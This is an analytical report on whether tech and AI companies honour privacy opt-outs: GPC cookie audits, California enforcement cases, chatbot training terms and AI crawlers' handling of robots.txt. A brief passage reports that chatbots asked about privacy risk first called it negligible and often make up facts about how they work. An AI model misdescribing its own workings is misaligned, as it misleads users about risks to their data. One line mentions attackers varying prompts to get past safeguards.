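The audit gives a failure rate of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. webXray divided the number of advertising cookies each company set with the GPC signal on by the number it set with the signal off. Google's 86% therefore means that GPC removed only about one in seven of its advertising cookies. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* describes this as tracking people in 86% of cases, which is not quite the same. Site owners may also account for some of the drop in Google's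 cookies, because they can stop its code from loading when they detect the signal.

For Google and Microsoft, the evidence is in the exchange between browser and server. The browser's request contained `Sec-GPC: 1`, and the server replied with an instruction to store an advertising cookie, named IDE in Google's case. Meta gives website owners code to paste into their pages, and webXray found nothing in it that checks for GPC. The code loads, reports the visit to Meta and sets a cookie whatever the visitor has chosen.

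All three companies rejected the findings. Google said the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work" and that it complies with the law. Microsoft said it does stop sharing data for personalised advertising when it receives GPC, but needs some cookies for operational purposes. Meta called the audit "a marketing ploy" and said that GPC restricts only certain uses of data and that website operators can override it.

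Microsoft's answer could be true, since outsiders can see a cookie but not what a company does with it. But webXray disputes that this cookie is operational. The cookie identifies a browser to Microsoft's advertising service for a year. Google did not explain the misunderstanding in its reported answer. Meta said, in effect, that the duty falls on someone else.

The company behind the audit has a commercial interest in finding violations. According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, the company markets its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own compliance. Its founder, Timothy Libert, carried out the study of DNT promises in privacy policies and later led cookie policy at Google.

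None of this makes the cookie counts wrong, and anyone with a browser can check the exchange with Google's server. The interest shows more in the headline estimate of $5.8 billion in potential penalties. webXray multiplied the average of six past penalties by the 4,170 sites that set advertising cookies, which assumes that California's law covers all of those sites and that regulators would penalise every one.

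### Inferring hidden use from advertisers' bids

Strings and cookies cannot show whether an advertiser is using data it already holds. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (Liu, Iqbal and Saxena, 2022) looked for signs of this in the prices advertisers offered. It tested opt-outs made through consent banners rather than GPC.

Researchers can read advertisers' bids when a website auctions its advertising space inside the visitor's browser, a practice called header bidding. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people whose interests they know, about 40% more than for new users in earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues. If advertisers still bid more for a sports fan than for a new user after both have opted out, they are probably still using what they know about the fan.

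The experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers created 16 personas, each a browser profile that visited 50 popular sites in one category, such as health or sports, so that trackers would learn its interest. A control profile stayed empty.
2. They ran one set of 17 profiles from Frankfurt and another from Northern California, giving every profile its own internet address.
3. They searched 100,000 popular sites for those that held auctions in the browser and used one of four consent tools: Cookiebot, Didomi, OneTrust or Quantcast. This left 352.
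4. Each profile visited each site nine times, opting out on the first visit and collecting bids on the other eight.
5. For comparison, they also collected bids after opting in.

They also watched for two kinds of data sharing. High bids from advertisers that had not appeared while a persona was browsing could mean that another company had passed them the persona's data. The browser's traffic showed cookie syncing, in which one advertising company sends another its identifier for a user.

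After opting out in California, all 16 personas attracted higher average bids than the control with Quantcast, as did 15 with Cookiebot and 14 with OneTrust, but only seven did with Didomi. The differences were often small. With Cookiebot, for example, the health persona's average was 0.38 per thousand views and the control's was 0.32. Also with Cookiebot, no persona's bids differed statistically significantly between opting out and opting in, in either California or Germany.

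The counts of cookie syncing vary much more. The table gives the average number of syncs per persona.

| Consent tool | Germany, opted out | Germany, opted in | California, opted out | California, opted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 1 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| Didomi | 3 | 223 | 42 | 170 |
| OneTrust | 14 | 27 | 96 | 81 |
| Quantcast | 45 | 169 | 130 | 174 |

Refusing consent in Germany usually reduced syncing sharply. In California, opting out did so only with Didomi, and with OneTrust syncing was slightly higher after opting out. This may be partly because Europe requires prior consent and California does not.

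The syncing counts are better evidence than the bids. In California, bids differed significantly for eight OneTrust personas, and all eight attracted higher bids after opting out than after opting in. Continued tracking cannot explain this, because advertisers should have at least as much information about a user who opts in. Perhaps the lowest bidders withdrew when a user refused consent, which would raise the average bid. With Didomi, even the control profile, which had no interests for advertisers to exploit, attracted significantly different bids after opting out.

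Comparing opted-out personas with an opted-out control avoids this problem, and these results mostly point towards continued use. However, the study's significance tests compared opting out with opting in, not personas with the control. Each location also had only one control profile, so anything odd about that profile would have affected all 16 comparisons.

Even a real difference in price would not show who was at fault. The personas had acquired their interests on other sites before they opted out, so some advertisers may have obtained the data lawfully. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with profiles that opted out first, and report that advertisers still appeared to use the data. But a website owner might have installed the consent tool incorrectly, letting trackers load before it could block them. The researchers did not check whether California's law covered each site, and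 they could not see auctions held on advertising companies' own servers.

The study therefore gives reasonable grounds to suspect that advertisers used data after an opt-out, but it does not identify a specific misuse by any one company. It was also possible only because part of the advertising market happens to display its prices in the user's browser. Tests of AI models have to rely instead on traces of data in the models' output.

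### How regulators found violations

California's Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency both enforce the CCPA. The table lists their main opt-out cases up to early 2026.

| Company | Date | Sum | Main opt-out failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC and did not disclose that it sold data |
| Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Made opting out needlessly difficult |
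| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Continued sharing data after people opted out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ignored GPC, and its opt-out form did not stop trackers |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Did not apply opt-outs fully across Disney+ and Hulu |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | $1.1 million | Ignored opt-out signals |

PPC Land also lists a 2026 penalty of $375,703 against Ford in an opt-out case.

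The Sephora case grew out of a 2021 sweep of online retailers. The Attorney General's staff checked whether data still went to other companies when a browser sent GPC, essentially the test researchers use. Sephora's data still did, and according to the Attorney General, the company failed to fix the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed.

Healthline publishes health information, so the pages people read there can suggest what illnesses they have. Its site kept sending data to dozens of advertising companies even when a visitor had used several opt-out methods at once. Its cookie banner also claimed to turn off tracking but did not. PPC Land attributes the continued sharing to a misconfigured opt-out mechanism.

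Honda came to the agency's attention during a review of companies that make internet-connected vehicles. The agency objected that Honda demanded more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out, and that its cookie tool required two steps to refuse tracking but only one to accept it. The Tractor Supply investigation began with a complaint from one customer in Placerville, California. The agency later went to court to make the company comply with a subpoena.

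The Attorney General began examining streaming companies, including Disney, in 2024. The Attorney General alleged that Disney often applied an opt-out only to the service or device where the customer made it, even if the customer was logged in to an account that Disney could recognise elsewhere.

In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep of businesses that appeared not to honour GPC. Regulators have mostly pursued failures that an outsider can at least partly see, such as trackers that keep running or an opt-out form that asks too much. None of the cases in the table depended on catching a company using lawfully collected data for a forbidden purpose. The companies in the table all run their own websites or apps, and none is an advertising intermediary of the kind that webXray tested.

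### Refusal and misconfiguration

The clearest evidence that legal force matters comes from privacy policies, where the same companies respond to two nearly identical signals. In Dawoud and colleagues' sample, 28.7% of CCPA-covered policies claimed to honour GPC, while 2.1% claimed to honour DNT. A third openly refused DNT, but only 0.2% refused GPC. The law almost eliminated open refusal of GPC, but 71% of the policies did not state what the company does with the signal.

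It is harder to tell whether the companies behind sites that fail GPC tests have decided to ignore the signal. Some failures are accidental. Raptive, which manages advertising for many independent websites, had put its GPC check in the wrong file, where it ran too late to affect a new visitor's first page. Hausladen and colleagues' crawler checked only that page, so it recorded all 192 Raptive sites in the sample as failing. In April 2024, only 15% of sites using the relevant parts of the GPP String passed the test based on that string. Correcting for the Raptive bug raises the figure to 36% and removes about a quarter of the apparent failures.

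Other results also look more like poor maintenance than policy. Forty-one newspaper sites owned by Lee Enterprises did not opt visitors out in December 2023, did so in February 2024 and had stopped again by April. Between 10% and 12% of sites with privacy strings sent contradictory ones, so whether a partner saw an opt-out depended on which string it read. A company set on defying the law would have little reason to send contradictory strings.

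The lack of a GPC check in Meta's tracking code is harder to excuse as an oversight. Meta publishes the code for millions of websites, and it defended its position when webXray pointed out that the check was missing. Leaving it out is a decision, although Meta would describe it as a correct reading of the law. It is less clear why many sites show no opt-out in any string. Their owners may have weighed a small chance of a penalty against lost revenue, or may not have known that they had to do anything.

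California law penalises intentional violations more heavily, with a maximum of $7,500 for each one and $2,500 for each of the others. But incentives also affect how long a mistake lasts. A publisher would lose money within hours if a fault switched off its advertising, so someone would fix it, whereas a fault that leaves tracking on costs the publisher nothing until an outsider complains. Raptive repaired its code after the researchers contacted every publisher named in their paper, and it was the only one to send a substantive reply.

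## What do AI developers promise about users' conversations?

California law defines what a website must do when it receives a GPC signal, but AI developers mostly define their own training opt-outs. Most large developers train on people's chatbot conversations unless the user opts out. They promise to leave an opted-out user's new conversations out of training, except for some that the user rates or that a safety filter flags. They can also change these terms later, as Anthropic did in 2025.

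### The terms for personal accounts

Developers tend to put the important details in help pages rather than in their main privacy policies. The most informative pages include Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Two academic studies supply some of the missing details. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five chatbots, including xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines six American developers, including Meta.

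| Chatbot and date of terms | Trains by default | Opt-out | Main scope exceptions | Retention | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), August to October 2026 | Yes | Account switch or privacy portal; covers new chats | Any conversation in which the user rates a reply | Up to 30 days after deletion, longer for security or legal reasons or if OpenAI has already de-identified the chat | For abuse, support and legal matters; opting out stops review for model improvement |
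| Claude (Anthropic), December 2025 to July 2026 | Yes, but new users see the choice at sign-up | Account switch; covers new and stored chats | Flagged chats, for safety models; rated conversations | Up to 30 days after deletion; 5 years if the user allows training; 2 years if flagged | For safety, and for improvement depending on settings and feedback |
| Gemini (Google), October 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity"; covers future chats | Feedback, plus the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data | 18 months by default; 72 hours after opting out; 3 years if reviewed | A subset of chats; safety review continues after opting out |
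| Copilot (Microsoft), August 2026 | Yes, except for under-18s and in six countries | Separate switches for conversations and voice; covers future chats | "Improvements" other than model training | 18 months by default | Yes, with no opt-out |
| Meta AI, May 2025 to March 2026 | Yes | Objection form in the EU; no clear route in the US | Not specified | As long as Meta needs the data | Yes, by contractors, according to press reports that King and colleagues cite |
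| Grok (xAI), February to June 2026 | Yes | Separate settings on X and grok.com | Any conversation in which the user rates a reply | Up to 30 days for deleted and private chats | By authorised staff, including for model improvement |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Policy permits it | Policy mentions a right to opt out, but Christakis found no clear instructions | Not specified | No clear period for reviewed chats | By authorised staff "when necessary" |

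Users lose more by opting out of training with some chatbots than with others. ChatGPT keeps a user's chat history whether or not they opt out. In Gemini, one setting controls both history and training, so people who opt out can't go back to last week's conversation, and they lose the connection to some other apps, including Google Workspace. Christakis argues that this pushes people who rely on their history to leave training on, which seems right. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok also offer temporary or private chats that aren't used for training, even if the user doesn't change the account setting, but these disappear from the history too.

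Microsoft's training opt-out for Copilot covers only future conversations. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft does not promise to leave stored chats out of future training, so someone who opts out after a year has no assurance about that year's chats. People who use Copilot without signing in get more protection by default, because Microsoft does not train on their conversations.

Copilot's opt-out is the least clear about what it covers. Microsoft warns that opting out does not stop it from using conversations for "other general product or system improvements" or for advertising. In its Copilot privacy FAQ, Microsoft adds that trained experts may review conversations to "build, evaluate, and improve" its AI models, and that nobody can opt out of human review. Microsoft may not use reviews of opted-out conversations to influence a model, but its wording does not rule out doing so without counting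 it as training.

Meta AI users' rights depend on where they live. According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), people in the EU can object through a form at any time, and Meta will honour every objection. The AI ethics lecturer David Evan Harris told PolitiFact in November 2025 that people in the US have no standardised legal right to opt out. Social media users had been sharing a form they believed would opt them out, but it only lets people report an answer that contains someone's personal information.

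A careful user's messages can also end up in AI training because of someone else's choice. Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. In March 2026, it clarified that it may train on messages shared this way.

X, the social network where many people use the chatbot Grok, lets them opt out of having their data used to train AI. But since January 2026, X's general terms have given it a licence to use people's prompts and the chatbot's answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks the licence may undercut the opt-out, and it is unclear which would prevail in a dispute.

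### What the two studies found

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices new users see. They then coded the documents by hand, largely using the principles of California's privacy law, and checked one another's work.

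They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is weaker for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use people's interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". A safer conclusion is that five of the six train on chats by default and Amazon probably does too.

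The study also shows how hard the terms are to find. The researchers had to read six separate documents to work out OpenAI's practices. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats. Google asks teenagers to opt in. For the other three, the researchers inferred the practice because the companies accept teenage users and mention no special treatment for them.

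Christakis covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and screenshots from 1 to 23 February 2026. All five developers allowed themselves to train on chats unless the user acted, and reserved the right to have people read them.

Christakis found that xAI, like OpenAI, lets a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Google and Anthropic also do this under their current terms. Google collects the feedback together with the user's last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The click looks like a rating of one answer, and xAI mentions its effect on a help page but not next to the opt-out.

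Many users probably do not expect this. In a British study that Christakis cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

Both studies examined policies and interfaces, and neither tested what developers do in practice. Christakis explicitly says the study did not audit what happens inside the companies. The findings show what developers allow themselves to do with conversations, but their actual use could be narrower or broader.

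Christakis also asked the five chatbots how likely it was that a user's unpublished ideas would reach other people. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions, in several cases moving sensitive work to a model that runs offline. As Christakis acknowledges, chatbots often make up facts about how they work, so their answers are poor evidence of the risk and no substitute for reading the terms.

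### One conversation under two sets of terms

Suppose a crime novelist who has opted out of training asks a chatbot how a poisoner might escape detection. An automated filter flags the question. The novelist gives the answer a thumbs-up, a reviewer reads the exchange, and a week later the novelist decides to delete it. The table follows the conversation through Claude, with the model improvement setting off, and through Gemini, with Keep activity off.

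| Event | Claude | May Anthropic train on it? | Gemini | May Google train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging | The chat stays in the novelist's history | No | Google keeps the chat for 72 hours | No, but Google may make anonymised data from it to improve its services |
| Safety flag | Anthropic may keep the chat for 2 years and the filter's scores for 7 | Yes, for safety models | Google may use the chat to protect itself, its users and the public | Unclear |
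| Thumbs-up | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to 5 years | Yes | Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Yes |
| Human review | A reviewer may read the chat after Anthropic unlinks it from the account | Only because of the flag or the thumbs-up | Google may keep the reviewed copy for up to 3 years | Yes, because of the thumbs-up |
| Deletion | The chat leaves the history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Unclear for the flagged and rated copies | The history contains nothing to delete, and the reviewed copy remains | Yes, for the reviewed copy |

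The thumbs-up makes the biggest difference because it gives both companies clear permission to train their main chatbots on the conversation, which neither had before. Google's exception is also much wider than Anthropic's. If the novelist had asked Gemini about a rash that morning, the thumbs-up in the afternoon would send Google that chat too, along with any files in it. Anthropic states that it does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations.

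The novelist clicked deliberately but triggered the safety filter unintentionally, and may never find out. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules on misuse. According to Christakis, Anthropic makes its filters by fine-tuning Claude. The novelist's question could therefore help train a language model, though not one that users talk to.

Google's position on flagged chats is less clear. It says that when Keep activity is off, future chats "won't be used to train our AI models" unless the user sends feedback. But its list of reasons for processing chats under European law includes "updating safety classifiers and model filters", and it does not say whether this covers people who have opted out. Google also says that users' Gemini settings do not control the anonymised data, but does not say whether that data can be used for training.

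Anthropic promises not to train future models on Claude chats that users delete, but it also says it keeps feedback data for five years. It does not specify which rule applies to a chat that a user rated and then deleted. Anthropic removes the user's identity from feedback before using it, so it may be unable to find the copy of a deleted chat in its feedback data.

The thumbs-up allowed training on this conversation, so evidence that a new version of Claude had learned from it would not prove a broken promise. If the user had not clicked it, the same finding would be serious evidence of a breach.

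### Different promises for businesses

Unlike consumers, business customers are generally opted out of training by default. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share it. The same applies to its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. A thumbs-down from an API user can send OpenAI a conversation only if the owner of the organisation's API account has turned on feedback sharing. Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to its business products, and Microsoft does not train Copilot on conversations from work accounts.

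Whether developers train on users' chats by default depends on the type of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic do so even for people who pay for personal plans such as ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max, so King and colleagues are not quite right to describe a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default. Large organisations have lawyers who read the terms and confidential data to protect, and a developer that trained on that data would risk losing the whole account. An individual has much less bargaining power. An employee who pastes a work document into a personal account gets only the personal terms, whatever the employer has negotiated.

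Business terms can change too. Some organisations have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), these customers must accept 30 days of storage from 9 June 2026 if they want to use its most capable models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations, and any access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. The change affects storage, not training, and customers who refuse it can keep using other models under the old terms.

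### How a promise can change without being broken

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic had a stricter rule than its main competitors. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), it would not train on a conversation unless the user opted in, the user reported the material to Anthropic (for instance, through the feedback buttons), or a safety review flagged it. Christakis's statement that Anthropic did not train on consumer chats "at all" in this period is right about the default but overlooks these exceptions.

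Anthropic announced the new terms in August 2025, in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up that asked them to accept the terms and contained a switch for allowing training on their conversations. According to Christakis, anyone who accepted without turning the switch off had agreed to training. Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that, users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. For those who allowed training, Anthropic also extended the time it keeps conversations from 30 days to five years.

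Anthropic presented this change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Both descriptions are fair, because users had to pass through a screen offering the choice and leaving the switch unchanged counted as consent.

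None of this broke the earlier promise, because the 2024 policy committed Anthropic only for as long as that policy applied. The new terms also covered only new or resumed chats, and people who declined kept the old arrangement. Still, someone who had picked Claude because it didn't train on chats by default could lose that protection by clicking through a pop-up.

Resuming an old chat with training switched on appears to make all of it available to Anthropic, which may use the entire related conversation when it trains on a chat. This would include something private that a user wrote in 2024, under the old rule, even if they add only one line today.

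Microsoft has changed its terms in smaller steps. In November 2024, Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* quoted Microsoft's promise that opting out would exclude a user's "past, present, and future" data from training. By August 2026, the promise covered only future conversations. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Microsoft did not train on the contents of uploaded files, but according to its current FAQ it does, after taking steps to remove identifying details. Microsoft also promised in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* not to train on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice", but the area is not on its current list of excluded countries. A person who opted out in 2024 can't tell from the current wording whether the old promise about past data still protects them.

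Some changes come with little or no notice. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that X switched on Grok training by default in 2024 without publicising it, and that the change became known only when users noticed the setting that July.

To show that a developer broke a promise, an investigator needs the terms that applied on the day of the conversation. Anthropic makes those terms easier to find than most developers do, because it keeps old privacy policies online and summarises the changes in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. But many of the exceptions to what the promises cover are in help pages, where Anthropic and OpenAI show only roughly how long ago they last edited the page.

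## Do AI developers honour websites' opt-outs?

The large AI developers' own training crawlers mostly seem to obey robots.txt, though few researchers have tested them. Programs that open a web page because a chatbot user asked about it obey much less often, and several of the companies that run them say robots.txt may not apply. Site owners can see both kinds of visit in their logs, but they can't see whether a developer obeys an instruction that concerns only training, such as the opt-out that four large developers agreed to support in October 2026.

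### Rules about visits and rules about use

A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules. Each group begins with a crawler's name and lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the group that names it, and uses the group marked `*` only if no other group does. Suppose a local newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
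Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first group disallows OpenAI's training crawler. The second works differently, because no crawler is named Google-Extended. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot, then checks the Google-Extended rule to decide how it may use them. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), the rule covers both training future Gemini models and "grounding", which means supplying Gemini with pages from Google's search index while it writes an answer. A site therefore can't opt out of training and still allow grounding.

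The newspaper's server log might then contain these lines, simplified and with invented addresses:

```
09:00:01  192.0.2.10    /robots.txt    GPTBot
09:00:04  192.0.2.10    /flood-report  GPTBot
09:12:30  192.0.2.77    /flood-report  ChatGPT-User
09:15:22  198.51.100.7  /flood-report  Googlebot
09:20:48  203.0.113.80  /flood-report  Chrome on macOS
```

Assuming the address is on OpenAI's published list, the second line would show a breach, because GPTBot fetched a page three seconds after reading the robots.txt file that closed the page to it. Without the first line, the case would be slightly weaker, because the standard lets crawlers use a saved copy of robots.txt for up to a day, and the owner might have changed the file that morning.

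ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, broke no rule here, because the last group allows every crawler that the file does not name. Googlebot had permission too. If Google then trained Gemini on the flood report, it would be ignoring the second group, but the log would look the same. The visitor using Chrome may be a reader or a scraper posing as one.

### How many sites refuse

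AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and retrieved a robots.txt file from 6,368 of them. Of those sites, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Only 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot, so evidently many owners want to appear in ChatGPT's search results without contributing to its training.

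AnswerIndex had first put the figure for GPTBot at 25.2%, because it counted another 715 sites, whose servers refused requests for robots.txt, as blocking all crawlers. Under the standard, a crawler that receives this kind of refusal may behave as if the site had no rules. Some of these sites' owners presumably installed security software to keep bots out, but as far as robots.txt is concerned, the bots are allowed in.

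Refusals are more common among sites that publish a lot of new material. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of large text collections, which found that AI restrictions covered almost none of the text in April 2023 but more than 5% a year later, including more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

### What the logs show about training crawlers

The evidence on training crawlers is fairly reassuring but limited. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites an earlier test in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all respected robots.txt.

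A broader experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), had more mixed results. The researchers changed the robots.txt files on their own servers and watched how bots that gave their names responded. Tools for search-engine optimisation obeyed most often, search engines' own crawlers were among the worst, and AI bots came in between. Some of the apparent breaches by otherwise obedient bots may have come from impostors using their names. An average for all AI bots is also a poor guide to any one developer, since a few careless operators can pull it down.

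*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from ScalePost, a company that monitors AI traffic on more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low percentage is not evidence that the companies ignore the rules, because a crawler that reads the file once a day and then fetches thousands of pages is behaving properly. The 0.15% amounts to 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 per site per day if ScalePost tracked 50 sites.

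### Programs that fetch pages for users

The most alarming figures come from TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages and so benefits when publishers worry about scraping. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the share in late 2024. According to Digiday, the share was 30% by the fourth quarter, and ChatGPT had the highest rate, 42%.

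TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to follow robots.txt. Its total combines training crawlers with fetchers, which open a page to answer one user's question. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reported, also from TollBit's data, that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetching for users' queries rose by around 33%. If fetchers ignore robots.txt more often than training crawlers do, this shift would raise the overall bypass rate even if no bot changed its behaviour, but it looks too small to explain why the rate more than doubled.

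TollBit's next report, covering the first half of 2026, treats fetchers separately. PPC Land reports that about 15% of the identified fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. Low counts for the newer fetchers are weak evidence that they comply, because few sites disallow them; only 9% of European sites disallowed Anthropic's Claude-User, for example.

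Most of these visits by OpenAI ignore websites' requests without breaking a promise by the company. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) cites documentation in which OpenAI explains that a user starts each visit. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its earlier wording about compliance. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will obey the file, so a confirmed visit by Claude-User to a disallowed page would break a commitment, unlike one by ChatGPT-User.

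The argument for exempting fetchers from robots.txt is that they do what a browser does, and nobody expects Firefox to check robots.txt before opening a link its user has clicked. Publishers can reply that a browser shows the reader the page, including the advertisements that pay for it, while a chatbot often gives the reader a summary that leaves no reason to visit. Both arguments have some force, but they are about who benefits from a page, not about training.

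Website owners can block bots at the network level rather than only asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, sells tools for this. Since 15 September 2026 it has by default blocked training crawlers and fetchers from pages with advertisements on newly added domains. If a customer chooses to block training, Cloudflare also treats Googlebot as a training crawler, because Google uses it for both search and training. The customer's site may then disappear from Google's search results. News publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt also lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land.

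### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around website owners' rules (summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). When a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, according to Cloudflare, the company sent a second crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac, used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between networks. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this crawler, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from the declared bots. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

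Cloudflare also described an experiment in which it registered new domains that search engines had not indexed, closed them to all bots, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. When Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT, its bot, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped.

Perplexity dismissed the post as a sales pitch. It said it only occasionally used BrowserBase, which runs cloud browsers for many customers, and that Cloudflare had mistaken BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that its assistant is the user's agent rather than a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user needs it and doesn't keep the page for training.

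The BrowserBase explanation could seriously undermine Cloudflare's traffic estimate. Cloudflare identified the disguised crawler from traffic patterns, using a method that outsiders can't repeat and that could misidentify traffic from a browser service shared by many companies. The experiment is harder to dismiss. If nobody else knew about the domains, Perplexity or a contractor must have fetched the pages after Cloudflare asked about them. Perplexity's argument about agents might justify ignoring robots.txt, but it doesn't justify using a false name, which also prevents site owners from blocking the visitor by other means.

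Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute because it had begun testing a system for charging AI crawlers the month before. Its account also concerns pages that Perplexity used to answer questions, so even if it is accurate, it is not evidence that Perplexity trained a model on them.

Cloudflare cited OpenAI's fetcher as an example of good behaviour in August 2025, but by the end of that year TollBit ranked ChatGPT as the worst offender for ignoring opt-outs.

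### Routes around a blocked crawler

An AI developer can obtain a site's pages without visiting the site, by paying another company to scrape them. Many companies sell this service, and TollBit (2026), which catalogues them, says that many do not follow robots.txt by default. The site's log might show the scraping company's visit, but usually not who the customer was.

Developers can also train on older copies of a site. Blocking CCBot keeps new pages out of Common Crawl, but pages collected earlier remain in datasets that developers have already downloaded. Paul Bannister of the advertising management company Raptive complained to reporters that the developers backing the new training opt-out had not promised to avoid either third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. He called the opt-out "window dressing" but conceded that it had some value.

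Pages can also enter training data through users' conversations. *Web Crawler Restrictions* gives the example of a site that blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. When a user asks about one of the site's articles, the text can become part of the chat. The developer may then train on that chat unless the user has opted out, even though the site blocked GPTBot.

A contract can override a website's opt-out. Technical SEO News, which published Sasson's article, reported that Meta's commercial terms from 30 October 2026 let Meta crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products. It advised those businesses to block Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent. A shop that advertises on Instagram may have agreed to these terms without realising it.

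### The Google search testimony

The best public evidence of what a developer did with opted-out pages comes from a US trial over how to restore competition in online search. In May 2025, a Justice Department lawyer questioned Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports the exchange.

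The lawyer, Diana Aguilar, asked whether Google's search organisation, once it had Gemini, could train the model on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search." The publishers' opt-out covered only work by Google DeepMind, so the search organisation could use the same pages to train products such as AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results.

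Aguilar then produced an internal document from August 2024 showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, because publishers had opted out. The judge asked whether opt-outs had removed half the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

The testimony indicates that Google did apply the opt-out to this data, removing 50% of it. Server logs could not have shown this. Modern training sets run to trillions of tokens, so that figure probably describes one collection rather than everything Gemini learned from. But the testimony also revealed an exception that few publishers can have had in mind when they blocked Google-Extended. Collins confirmed that Google's search organisation was able to train on the excluded pages, though not that it had done so.

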